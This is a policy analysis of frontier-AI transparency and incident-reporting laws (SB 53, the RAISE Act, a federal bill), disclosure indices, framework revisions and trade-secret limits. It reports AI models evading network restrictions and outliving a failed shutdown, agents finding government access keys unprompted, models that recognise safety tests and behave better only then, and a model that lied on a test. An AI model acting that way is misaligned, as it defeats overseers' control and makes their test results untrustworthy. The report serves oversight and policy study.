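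A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives little protection if the company's monitoring fails. If OpenAI did not know about the attack, a 15-day limit could not have started until Hugging Face called. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

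OpenAI has disclosed more than the definition appears to require. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes six such reports. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents found developer keys for accessing Education Department data, and that others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. The agents apparently obtained nothing confidential, but OpenAI warned the agencies. These events injured nobody, and Condon's account mentions no deception of OpenAI, so a less forthcoming company could probably have kept them from the states.

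A federal bill by Senator Jerry Moran would cover more kinds of incidents. According to the business news site PYMNTS, citing Reuters, companies would have to report unauthorised access to model weights and attempts by models to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards. The PYMNTS summary doesn't mention any requirement that someone be hurt before an incident must be reported.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

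On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the public internet. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web for a search task, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

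OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Condon reports that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing the incidents at government websites. According to IANS, OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had improved its test security after the Hugging Face attack, but not enough.

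No published account mentions injury or catastrophic damage, so the duty to report in California depends on the clause about deceptive models. The event fits parts of that clause, because network restrictions are a control and the model got around them. It did so during an ordinary training task, so the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour seems not to apply. The model must also have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A half-trained model might fall short of this, but the statute also counts the computation spent on any earlier model it was built from. Forkast describes the run as reinforcement learning, which usually continues the training of an existing model.

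Deception is harder to establish. A model that tries several routes and finds one open has evaded a control but hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. OpenAI might be able to tell from its logs whether the model disguised its requests, concealed the access in its answers or interfered with the monitoring. If so, OpenAI would still have to judge whether the manner of the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. That would depend on what the model could do online and what it tried to do there.

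The failed shutdown is a reason to take the event seriously, but it is stronger evidence about OpenAI's safeguards than about the model's conduct. OpenAI also admitted that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough, included the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

Based on the published facts, the event was probably not reportable. If the logs did contain evidence of deception, and OpenAI discovered the incident on the day it happened, California's deadline was 5 October. New York's 72-hour deadline could have expired on 23 September if its law had been in force. News of the pause appeared on 26 September, which would have been early enough for California but possibly too late for New York.

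The quarterly summaries might not have included the event either. They cover risk from "internal use", and a model in training is not clearly in use, even though the definition of catastrophic risk includes development.

### Reporting before and during training

Some researchers have proposed that companies report to authorities much earlier. In 2024 Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, others in the industry and civil society. The state laws adopted only part of this proposal. Officials in California and New York may pass incident reports to other public bodies, but neither statute provides a way to warn other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. Those developers may have to wait for the states' anonymised yearly reports.

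Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, asks what companies should disclose before a training run begins. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to share with governments, among others, what they could not safely publish. Belfield suggests that they disclose:

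- the expected dates of the run and the computing power it will use;
- the training data, including whether it contains biological sequences;
- the model's expected abilities and risks, and how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- the location and ownership of the computing cluster, and its security;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

With this notice, a government could reserve time for its evaluators, help protect the cluster from spies and prepare public services for the new model. It could also check the company's figures against one another. Suppose that a company plans to train for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The total is

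100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

If the company had declared only 5 × 10^25, the authority would have reason to ask questions. Belfield extends this comparison to the data and the expected abilities using scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's performance improves with more data and computation. Scaling laws are not exact, so the company would also need to tell the authority about surprises during the run.

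When Belfield wrote, companies had to report some of this to the US government under Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The state laws have no equivalent requirement. The EU comes closer with Article 52 of the AI Act, which requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk. The company may learn this before training ends.

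Companies may object that competitors could use training dates and computing power to work out when a model will appear, how good it will be and what it cost. Belfield repeatedly answers that governments must weigh this commercial harm against the public benefit, but doesn't say how. For most items the conflict is smaller than it seems, because confidential disclosure would provide much of the benefit. For example, an evaluator or a cybersecurity agency can use a start date that competitors never see. Schools and employment services would also like advance notice, but they could manage with an approximate date.

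### Disclosing AI's part in building AI

If AI does more of the work of developing new models, those models may arrive faster than regulators can revise their rules. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, sets out a detailed scheme for such disclosure.

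The August scheme would cover companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike a revenue test, this would include a well-funded laboratory that has no products. ARI bases its timetable on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer would file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research.

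The filings would be based on measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies could supplement these with their own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI has replaced. They would also report the share of the AI's work that people examine. If agents made 5,000 changes to a company's software in a quarter and engineers examined 250 of them, the company would report 5 per cent. If the share fell to 1 per cent in the next quarter, the regulator would have a warning that human oversight was weakening, even if nothing had gone wrong.

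ARI argues that the automation of AI research needs its own disclosures because human oversight declines as automation grows, and because the companies hold the evidence about where it leads. Some people expect AI research to accelerate out of control once AI conducts it, while others expect it to stall. Regular filings would help governments find out which is happening.

The share of computing power is a checkable but crude measure. One company might use 3 per cent of its computing power for agents that write nearly all its code, while another uses 30 per cent for automated experiments that produce nothing useful. The regulator would learn more from tracking changes at one company over time than from comparing the two.

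It is also unclear what should count as AI improving itself. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the term covers using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica raises this as a problem for proposals to pause or ban self-improvement, where the definition determines what is illegal. It is less of a problem for a reporting duty, since a company can describe both activities without anyone deciding whether they qualify. But ARI's four-day deadline needs a definition of "material change", or each company will choose its own.

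### The case against wider duties

Wider reporting duties cost money, some of which would be spent on models that pose little danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition of the frontier would subject relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. Belfield replies that companies already hold the information that early reports would contain, and that writing it up costs a small fraction of what a training run does. This is persuasive for start dates and computing power, but ARI's measures would take more work, since a company might have to classify its computing by purpose and degree of autonomy for the first time.

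When state laws are similar, complying with each new one takes little extra work. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for the overlapping parts of the Illinois law. This is a reason to write new duties in a common form, and it gives companies an interest in a single federal rule.

The security risk is a more serious objection. A thief would value a government file that lists where every training cluster is, how each company guards its weights and which weaknesses it has yet to fix. Belfield proposes that companies tell the public only whether their security meets their commitments, and give governments the details. This keeps the details from competitors but makes the agency's computers a target. The agency should therefore ask only for details it can use and protect.

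Officials may also receive more reports than they can read. Suppose five companies each run a million agent tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 includes an attempt to get around a restriction. If every attempt were reportable, the state would receive 50 reports a day, or about 18,000 a year. Reviewing them at two hours each would take about 20 full-time staff. Most reports would concern trivial events, and a tired reviewer could easily miss a serious one. The Moran bill could produce this result if it is read as requiring companies to report every attempt to evade oversight.

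A narrower rule could avoid much of this. Companies could file a separate report each time a model gained access it was not supposed to have or someone stole its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. They could report failed attempts as quarterly totals. The state would then have received a separate report on OpenAI's September event and a single total for thousands of blocked attempts.

A duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for problems, since it need not report what it has not found. To reduce this temptation, ARI would never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith. These protections do not help when a company avoids looking, so a reporting law also needs minimum standards for monitoring.

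## How much companies disclose and how far it informs

Because the state laws are so new, most measurements of companies' openness concern what the companies chose to publish.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest of these measurements is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. Foundation models are large models that can serve many purposes, and they include frontier models. In the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators.

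Each indicator covers one thing a company could disclose, such as how much computing power it used in the final training run, and the company earns a point if it discloses enough. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself (including its risks and tests), and 36 its distribution and use. The team drew its original list from research on AI transparency and rewrote it for 2025, when an advisory board and outside researchers reviewed the changes.

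The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their main models, and the team compiled reports on six other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. AI agents helped with the search, but researchers reviewed everything the agents found. The average score was 40.69, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
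|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, and at least one of them, AI21 Labs, was far from the frontier. It reported in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. The companies that matter most to a frontier regulator scored much lower. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies try to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

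Companies' average score on Stanford CRFM's transparency index was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell in 2025. Some of the rise came from a change of method, because companies began to submit their own reports and published new information in them. Some of the fall may also be due to method. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators harder to meet and added four companies, two of which scored lowest. But companies that the team had scored before also did worse. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies had plainly become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions that it had reported a year earlier.

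Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. Computing power matters to regulators because the legal thresholds depend on it. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had memorized the answer.

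The index measures openness to the public, so it does not count confidential reports to regulators, such as the summaries of internal-use risk that companies send to California. An early version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal-use risk, but legislators removed this requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The index also contains few indicators of institutional transparency, such as whether a company discloses its organisation chart, risk thresholds and whistleblower protections.

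A company's score may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats an investigator. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

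### Changes that companies do not announce

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much readers could learn about such changes from the companies' own accounts. Zhu collected twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act or how strong the obligation was.

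Companies had published accounts of eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 118 of the changes (30 per cent) at all. For another 134 (34 per cent), they mentioned the commitment or the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Under Zhu's strict standard, the accounts count as silent on both groups, which together make up 64 per cent of the changes.

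Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under the strict standard, companies made 70 per cent of these changes silently, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It changed the threshold to acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

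Language models did much of the coding, and no other person independently checked Zhu's decisions. When models repeated part of the work, their results mostly matched Zhu's on whether an account mentioned a change at all, but matched less often on whether it described the change fully. The 30 per cent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 per cent figure.

The study does not show that any company broke the law, since a company can provide a justification for changing its framework without listing what changed. Companies did not mention 60 per cent of the changes in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, but they give no sign of improvement.

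Longer accounts of revisions would not solve the problem, since Zhu found that an account's length was only weakly related to how much it revealed. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show every change. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

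ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far, the Midas Project, a non-profit, has made the most prominent public allegations under the law.

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the Midas Project argued that this rating triggered safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied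 only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which says it will assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. By September it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleged at least three breaches. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control.

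Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them, which would break a commitment in its own framework. If it did assign them, its published summaries may not have been detailed enough. An official could find out which happened by asking OpenAI for the assessments.

The Midas Project also accuses Google, in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google promises in its framework to run an evaluation when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1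 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the Deep Think update had already been running on the new model.

In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, when SB 53 was not yet in force, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. It said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

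These are a critic's accusations, and the companies may have unpublished evidence. But xAI and OpenAI, in the February case, both defended themselves by interpreting rules they had written. More disclosure would not settle such disputes unless the rules were also precise enough for an outsider to apply.

### Three fallacies about disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that require companies to describe their training data. The same mistakes can make a safety report uninformative, even if it contains everything the law requires.

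A *specification gap* exists when the information a law requires cannot serve the law's purpose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data include personal information, but this does not tell people whether the data include information about them. To find out, they would need a way to ask whether a particular document is in the dataset, which a longer summary would not provide.

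Safety reports can have the same gap. Suppose a company reports that a model failed to complete a cyberattack in testing, but not how many attempts it had or which tools it could use. An official could not tell from this whether a determined attacker would succeed. A report also becomes less useful if the company later changes the model, a problem that ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* calls documentation drift. Companies could address this by stating which version they tested and reporting again after significant updates.

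An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody can ensure that a company's disclosures are accurate. Shen and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot learn by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data. Even a model that has memorised a text may never reproduce it, so its outputs do not show everything it was trained on. Similarly, a company could understate the dangers of a model it uses internally if no outsider can check its reports.

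*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges this risk but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use against them if the claims later prove false. California's suit against OpenAI partly supports this argument, because it treats the company's public assurances about safe testing as misleading. But the attack on Hugging Face prompted the state's investigation, and a company whose failures harm no outsider may never face such scrutiny. Somebody has to check companies' claims, for example through audits or inspections, because publishing more of them would not close this gap.

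An *impact gap* exists when accurate information changes neither what companies do nor what the public understands. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* finds that SB 53 produces plenty of disclosure but includes no check on whether readers understand it. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about transparency in generative AI. Only 28 per cent of users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of people who build AI products and 49 per cent of policymakers. The survey included just 56 policymakers, many recruited through personal contacts, and did not ask about confidential reports to regulators.

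Clearer and more comparable reports might help officials understand what companies tell them, but changing companies' behaviour takes more than disclosure. For instance, a law could require the regulator to open an inquiry when a company reports that a model has passed a certain danger threshold.

### Transparency washing

An impact gap can arise by accident, but it can also benefit the company. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who argues that transparency washing can serve large technology companies by creating an illusion of substantive change. Intent is hard to prove, but one can compare what a company publishes with what the law requires it to do.

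Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the law does not bind Anthropic to the more detailed commitments in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from that policy its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

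Gallagher also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. Karnofsky said the original policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's test results less trustworthy, and a looser one may produce more honest reports.

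The remedy for transparency washing is a minimum standard written by someone other than the company. More disclosure would not be enough, because a company can publish more without taking on new obligations. Nor would an audit, if the auditor only checked whether the company had followed a weak framework. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers probably should not write the standard themselves and points to accounting, where an expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

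### What companies do not know about their models

A company can misinform a regulator even when it is honest. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on its judgement that the model could not work independently for long periods. Nolan reports that the company has said it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on indirect tests, so disclosing every result would not have settled whether the model needed the extra safeguards.

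SB 53 bans false or misleading statements but exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to the California Assembly. Without this exemption, companies might say as little as possible about uncertain risks. But the exemption also means a company with poor tests can mistakenly reassure the public without breaking the rule.

Disclosures would be more useful to regulators if companies reported how confident they are in a result, which abilities they did not test and what evidence would change their conclusions. A regulator could then ask for more tests or more caution where the evidence is weak. If nobody yet knows how to measure an ability, only research can provide a method.

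### Models that recognise safety tests

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research finding that some models can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A test scenario may contain clues, such as an implausible company or a conveniently placed password. If a model behaves better when it notices them, its developer may publish an accurate test result that gives a false picture of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

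A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability b when it does not recognise a test, never misbehaves when it does, and recognises a share r of all tests. The company will then measure a rate of misbehaviour of

(1 − r) × b

If a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't detect a test, but detects 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, the company will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5 per cent. The rate in ordinary use will be ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the company's estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

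A company could correct its test results if it knew how often the model recognised that it was being tested. It can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Companies should therefore publish their estimate of this rate and how they reached it, along with the test results. This would at least warn regulators when a reassuring result deserves little trust.

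Rost contrasts this problem with the secrecy around the sentencing software that ProPublica investigated. A court could order the software's maker to reveal its formula, and a statistician could then assess it. Rost argues that even full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. This is too pessimistic if it means that access is useless. Although current methods of explaining models are unreliable, researchers with access can at least compare a model's internal workings during tests and ordinary tasks.

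Companies also need to test models in ways the models cannot distinguish from real work, and to monitor them in ordinary use. The states will get little of this evidence from incident reports as long as the definition of a critical safety incident stays so narrow.

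## Trade secrecy and the constitutional limits on compelled disclosure

California and New York let companies redact trade secrets from their safety documents before publication, so the published versions can lawfully leave out informative detail. If a state removed that right and made companies publish their secrets, the US Constitution might require the state to compensate them. Both protections depend on what counts as a trade secret, and American law defines the term very broadly.

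### What counts as a trade secret

State and federal definitions of a trade secret differ in detail, but *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists two general requirements. The information must be secret, meaning that the company protects it and the public does not already know it. It must also be commercially valuable because it is secret, so that the company would lose an advantage if a competitor learned it.

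A model's weights usually meet both requirements for a trade secret. The company guards them closely, and a rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. The weights remain secret after release if customers can only send questions to the model over the internet, but a company that lets people download them permanently gives up the secret.

Whether a training method qualifies as a trade secret depends on how detailed the information is. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh explains that specific instructions are easier to protect than general descriptions because competitors can follow them. Disclosing that a company filters its training data reveals little, but a new rule for deciding which documents to discard may well be a trade secret if it produces a better model for the same money. Knowledge that a method does not work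 may well be one too, since a rival could use it to skip the failed experiment.

An original safety test procedure can qualify as a trade secret if it saves time or money, but a public benchmark cannot. The test's result is harder to claim as a trade secret. Suppose a model completed a dangerous task in 30 of 100 attempts. The company may want to hide this because it would alarm customers and officials, but that does not give the result competitive value. The result would qualify only if rivals could profit from it, for instance by learning how far ahead the company is.

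According to Hattingh, the mere fact that a model has a certain capability can be a trade secret if the company treats it as one and would lose its competitive edge by revealing it. A rival who knows that a goal is reachable can invest in it with less risk. Ding's model of safety warnings, in which a warning may prompt a rival to speed up, relies on the same effect. This trade secret claim is especially awkward for regulators, who first need to know whether a dangerous capability exists. Release usually ends the secret, since users can then see what the model does. Before release, the claim could cover internal models that outsiders cannot test.

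Companies in other industries have relied on this breadth. Hattingh lists claims of trade secrecy over fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that inform criminal sentences. Often a court decides whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, so in the meantime a company can treat a doubtful claim as valid.

### Why AI companies depend on secrecy

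Patents and copyright continue to apply after publication, but Musser explains why neither suits frontier AI well. The US Copyright Office regards the output of AI models as uncopyrightable, and a model's weights have no human author because a mathematical process produces them. A patent must define a specific invention, and a new algorithm or architecture may be too abstract to qualify. Much of the progress in AI also comes from better data, more computing power, good management and technical know-how, which are hard to define in a patent application. Trade secret law protects all of these, but only until they become public, so companies rely heavily on security and on secrecy agreements with their staff.

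AI is also unusually easy to imitate or manipulate from limited information. Musser describes three techniques. In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on the answers of a rival's model, to reproduce that model's behaviour at much lower cost. Membership inference uses carefully chosen questions to find out whether particular data was in the training set. In data poisoning, an attacker who knows roughly how a developer collects data can plant a few manipulated items online, so that a model trained on them misbehaves.

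Attacks on models justify less secrecy about safety than they might seem to. Distillation and membership inference work through access to the model, which the company already sells, so redacting a safety report would not prevent them. The risk of data poisoning is a good reason to be vague about data sources, but because poisoning is sabotage, a company could redact those details on cybersecurity grounds without claiming a trade secret. A more serious risk is that a short description reveals which idea worked, since a competent rival can often reconstruct the rest.

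### Redaction under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have almost identical redaction rules, which cover only the documents that a frontier developer publishes. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Neither statute expressly lets a developer redact the incident reports and internal-use summaries that it sends to the state, although the developer writes them and can leave details out.

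Two weeks before SB 53 became law, Hattingh criticised four draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. The drafts let companies withhold trade secrets even when the public needed them to judge a danger, and provided no procedure for contesting doubtful claims of trade secrecy. Most of this criticism also applies to the final texts in California and New York.

| Issue | Drafts, according to Hattingh | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as amended |
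|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets a company may redact | Whatever it considers necessary | What is "necessary" to protect them | Same as California |
| Explanation of a redaction | Required as far as secrecy permits, with no test of whether it is good enough | Same | Same |
| State's right to the full text | Attorney General may request it, except in California | No specific right | No specific right; the new office may consider requiring companies to submit frameworks |
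| Procedure for contesting a redaction | None | None | None |
| Exception for safety-critical information | None | None | None |

In both states, however, redactions are easier to challenge than the criticism suggests. The statutes permit only necessary redactions, and a court need not accept the company's opinion of what is necessary. Large frontier developers can also face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", and the Attorney General could argue that an excessively redacted framework is not compliant. But the Attorney General might have to use general investigative powers, such as the subpoenas that California served on OpenAI, to obtain the redacted text, which the company must keep for five years.

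Companies can also keep information secret by leaving it out of their disclosures entirely. They must describe the kind of material they redact, but they do not have to explain what they never included. A sentence about "proprietary evaluations" might satisfy SB 53's looser wording, while New York's requirement for detail gives an official a better argument that something is missing. Under either law, counting redactions would understate how much companies withhold.

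### A test that a rival could copy from one sentence

Hattingh gives an example of a lawful redaction that defeats the purpose of the document. A developer invents a very efficient safety test that any competitor could reverse-engineer from its basic premise, so the developer may redact the whole procedure.

Suppose eight specialists normally need six weeks to find out whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network. One company discovers that a model's score on a certain kind of logic puzzle predicts the answer, and that the test takes only an afternoon. This discovery is secret, and it is valuable because it lets the company release models weeks earlier than its rivals. Anyone who learns which kind of puzzle it is can do the same.

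A company might report that its model scored below the danger threshold on a proprietary test, and withhold the test's method as a trade secret. Under SB 53, this may be a full explanation of the redaction. But readers cannot judge whether the test predicts the ability to attack a network without knowing what the test is, and the company cannot solve this by revealing only part of it.

It could instead publish evidence of how well the test works, such as that the quick test agreed with the full assessment for 19 of 20 earlier models and wrongly classified the other, a dangerous model, as safe. This would tell readers a good deal without helping a rival. Readers would still have to trust the company's figures, and could not tell whether the next model had become good at the puzzle for some unrelated reason, such as practising it in training. An official who knew the premise in confidence could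 run both tests on the new model and compare the results.

The example also shows that keeping a better safety test secret prevents rivals from using it to improve the testing of their own models. Secrecy about training methods does not have this drawback, because when rivals copy a method, the inventor loses a lead and the public may be no safer.

### A public-interest exception

Hattingh proposes two changes to the redaction rules. The more important is a public-interest exception, under which a company could not redact a trade secret that people need to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still redact the same passage on other grounds, such as public safety. The other change would let lawmakers list information that always stays protected, such as model weights, and information that companies must always publish,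 such as the descriptions of testing techniques that readers need to judge whether the tests are adequate.

The other change is a procedure for reviewing redactions:

1. The company sends its redactions and its reasons to the Attorney General.
2. The Attorney General checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the Attorney General objects, the company can respond and suggest another way to provide the information.
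4. The company publishes the corrected document.

Lawmakers could make the review optional or compulsory, decide how strong the company's reasons must be, or give the work to an independent body. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already require companies to defend claims of secrecy, and the federal rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge to a claim. The exception has precedents too. California denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosures about storage tanks to protect public health, even if they reveal a trade secret.

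Hattingh argues that the exception would not burden companies much, because a company would at first decide for itself whether it applied. This is also a weakness, because without review, a company that wants to hide a bad test can conclude that the public is already well enough informed, and nobody will contradict it. In the puzzle example, the company would say that its figures on 20 earlier models were sufficient, and the Attorney General might reply that they were not. The review procedure would let them compromise, perhaps by having an outside evaluator run the test and publish a verdict.

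Companies have a serious case for strong trade secret protection. When xAI sued California over a law on training data, it said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later argued that the law would give competitors "a roadmap" to how it develops its models, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reported. A company cannot regain a secret once it is lost, and frontier developers often have no patent or copyright protection to use instead. They would also have less reason to fund new research if they had to publish every useful discovery.

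This reasoning is strongest for training methods, because competitors want them most and the public has the least need to know them. It also applies to safety tests, since a company that must publish a new test immediately may prefer to keep using the old one. But the reasoning is much weaker against confidential disclosure than against publication, because confidential disclosure doesn't give competitors the information.

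### Takings law, step by step

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment prevents the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. It does not forbid the taking itself. When a company claims that a disclosure law takes its trade secrets, a court works through several questions:

1. Is the information property? If it is not a trade secret, the claim fails here.
2. Does the law eliminate all economically beneficial use of the property? If so, it is a taking "per se", without any weighing of other factors.
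3. If some value remains, is there a taking under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978)? The court weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.
4. If there is a taking, can the owner obtain compensation?

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had submitted data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. When it submitted some of the data, federal law guaranteed that the data would stay secret. Congress then let the EPA use the data when considering competitors' applications, and publish some of it to protect health and the environment. The Court held that Monsanto could reasonably rely on the guarantee, so the government owed compensation for breaking it. Monsanto had no such claim for data it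 submitted after the law changed, because by then it knew the terms.

Courts have rarely applied this ruling to disclosure laws. Musser knows of only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to reveal their products' ingredients, which the state could publish if doing so might reduce risks to public health. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled against the state. Hattingh explains that nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from a long legal tradition of letting them keep their ingredients secret.

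The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought the law destroyed the companies' property completely, because a trade secret stops being a trade secret once the public knows it. The other thought that the rule about total loss applied only to land, but that the law still failed the *Penn Central* test. The decision does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits.

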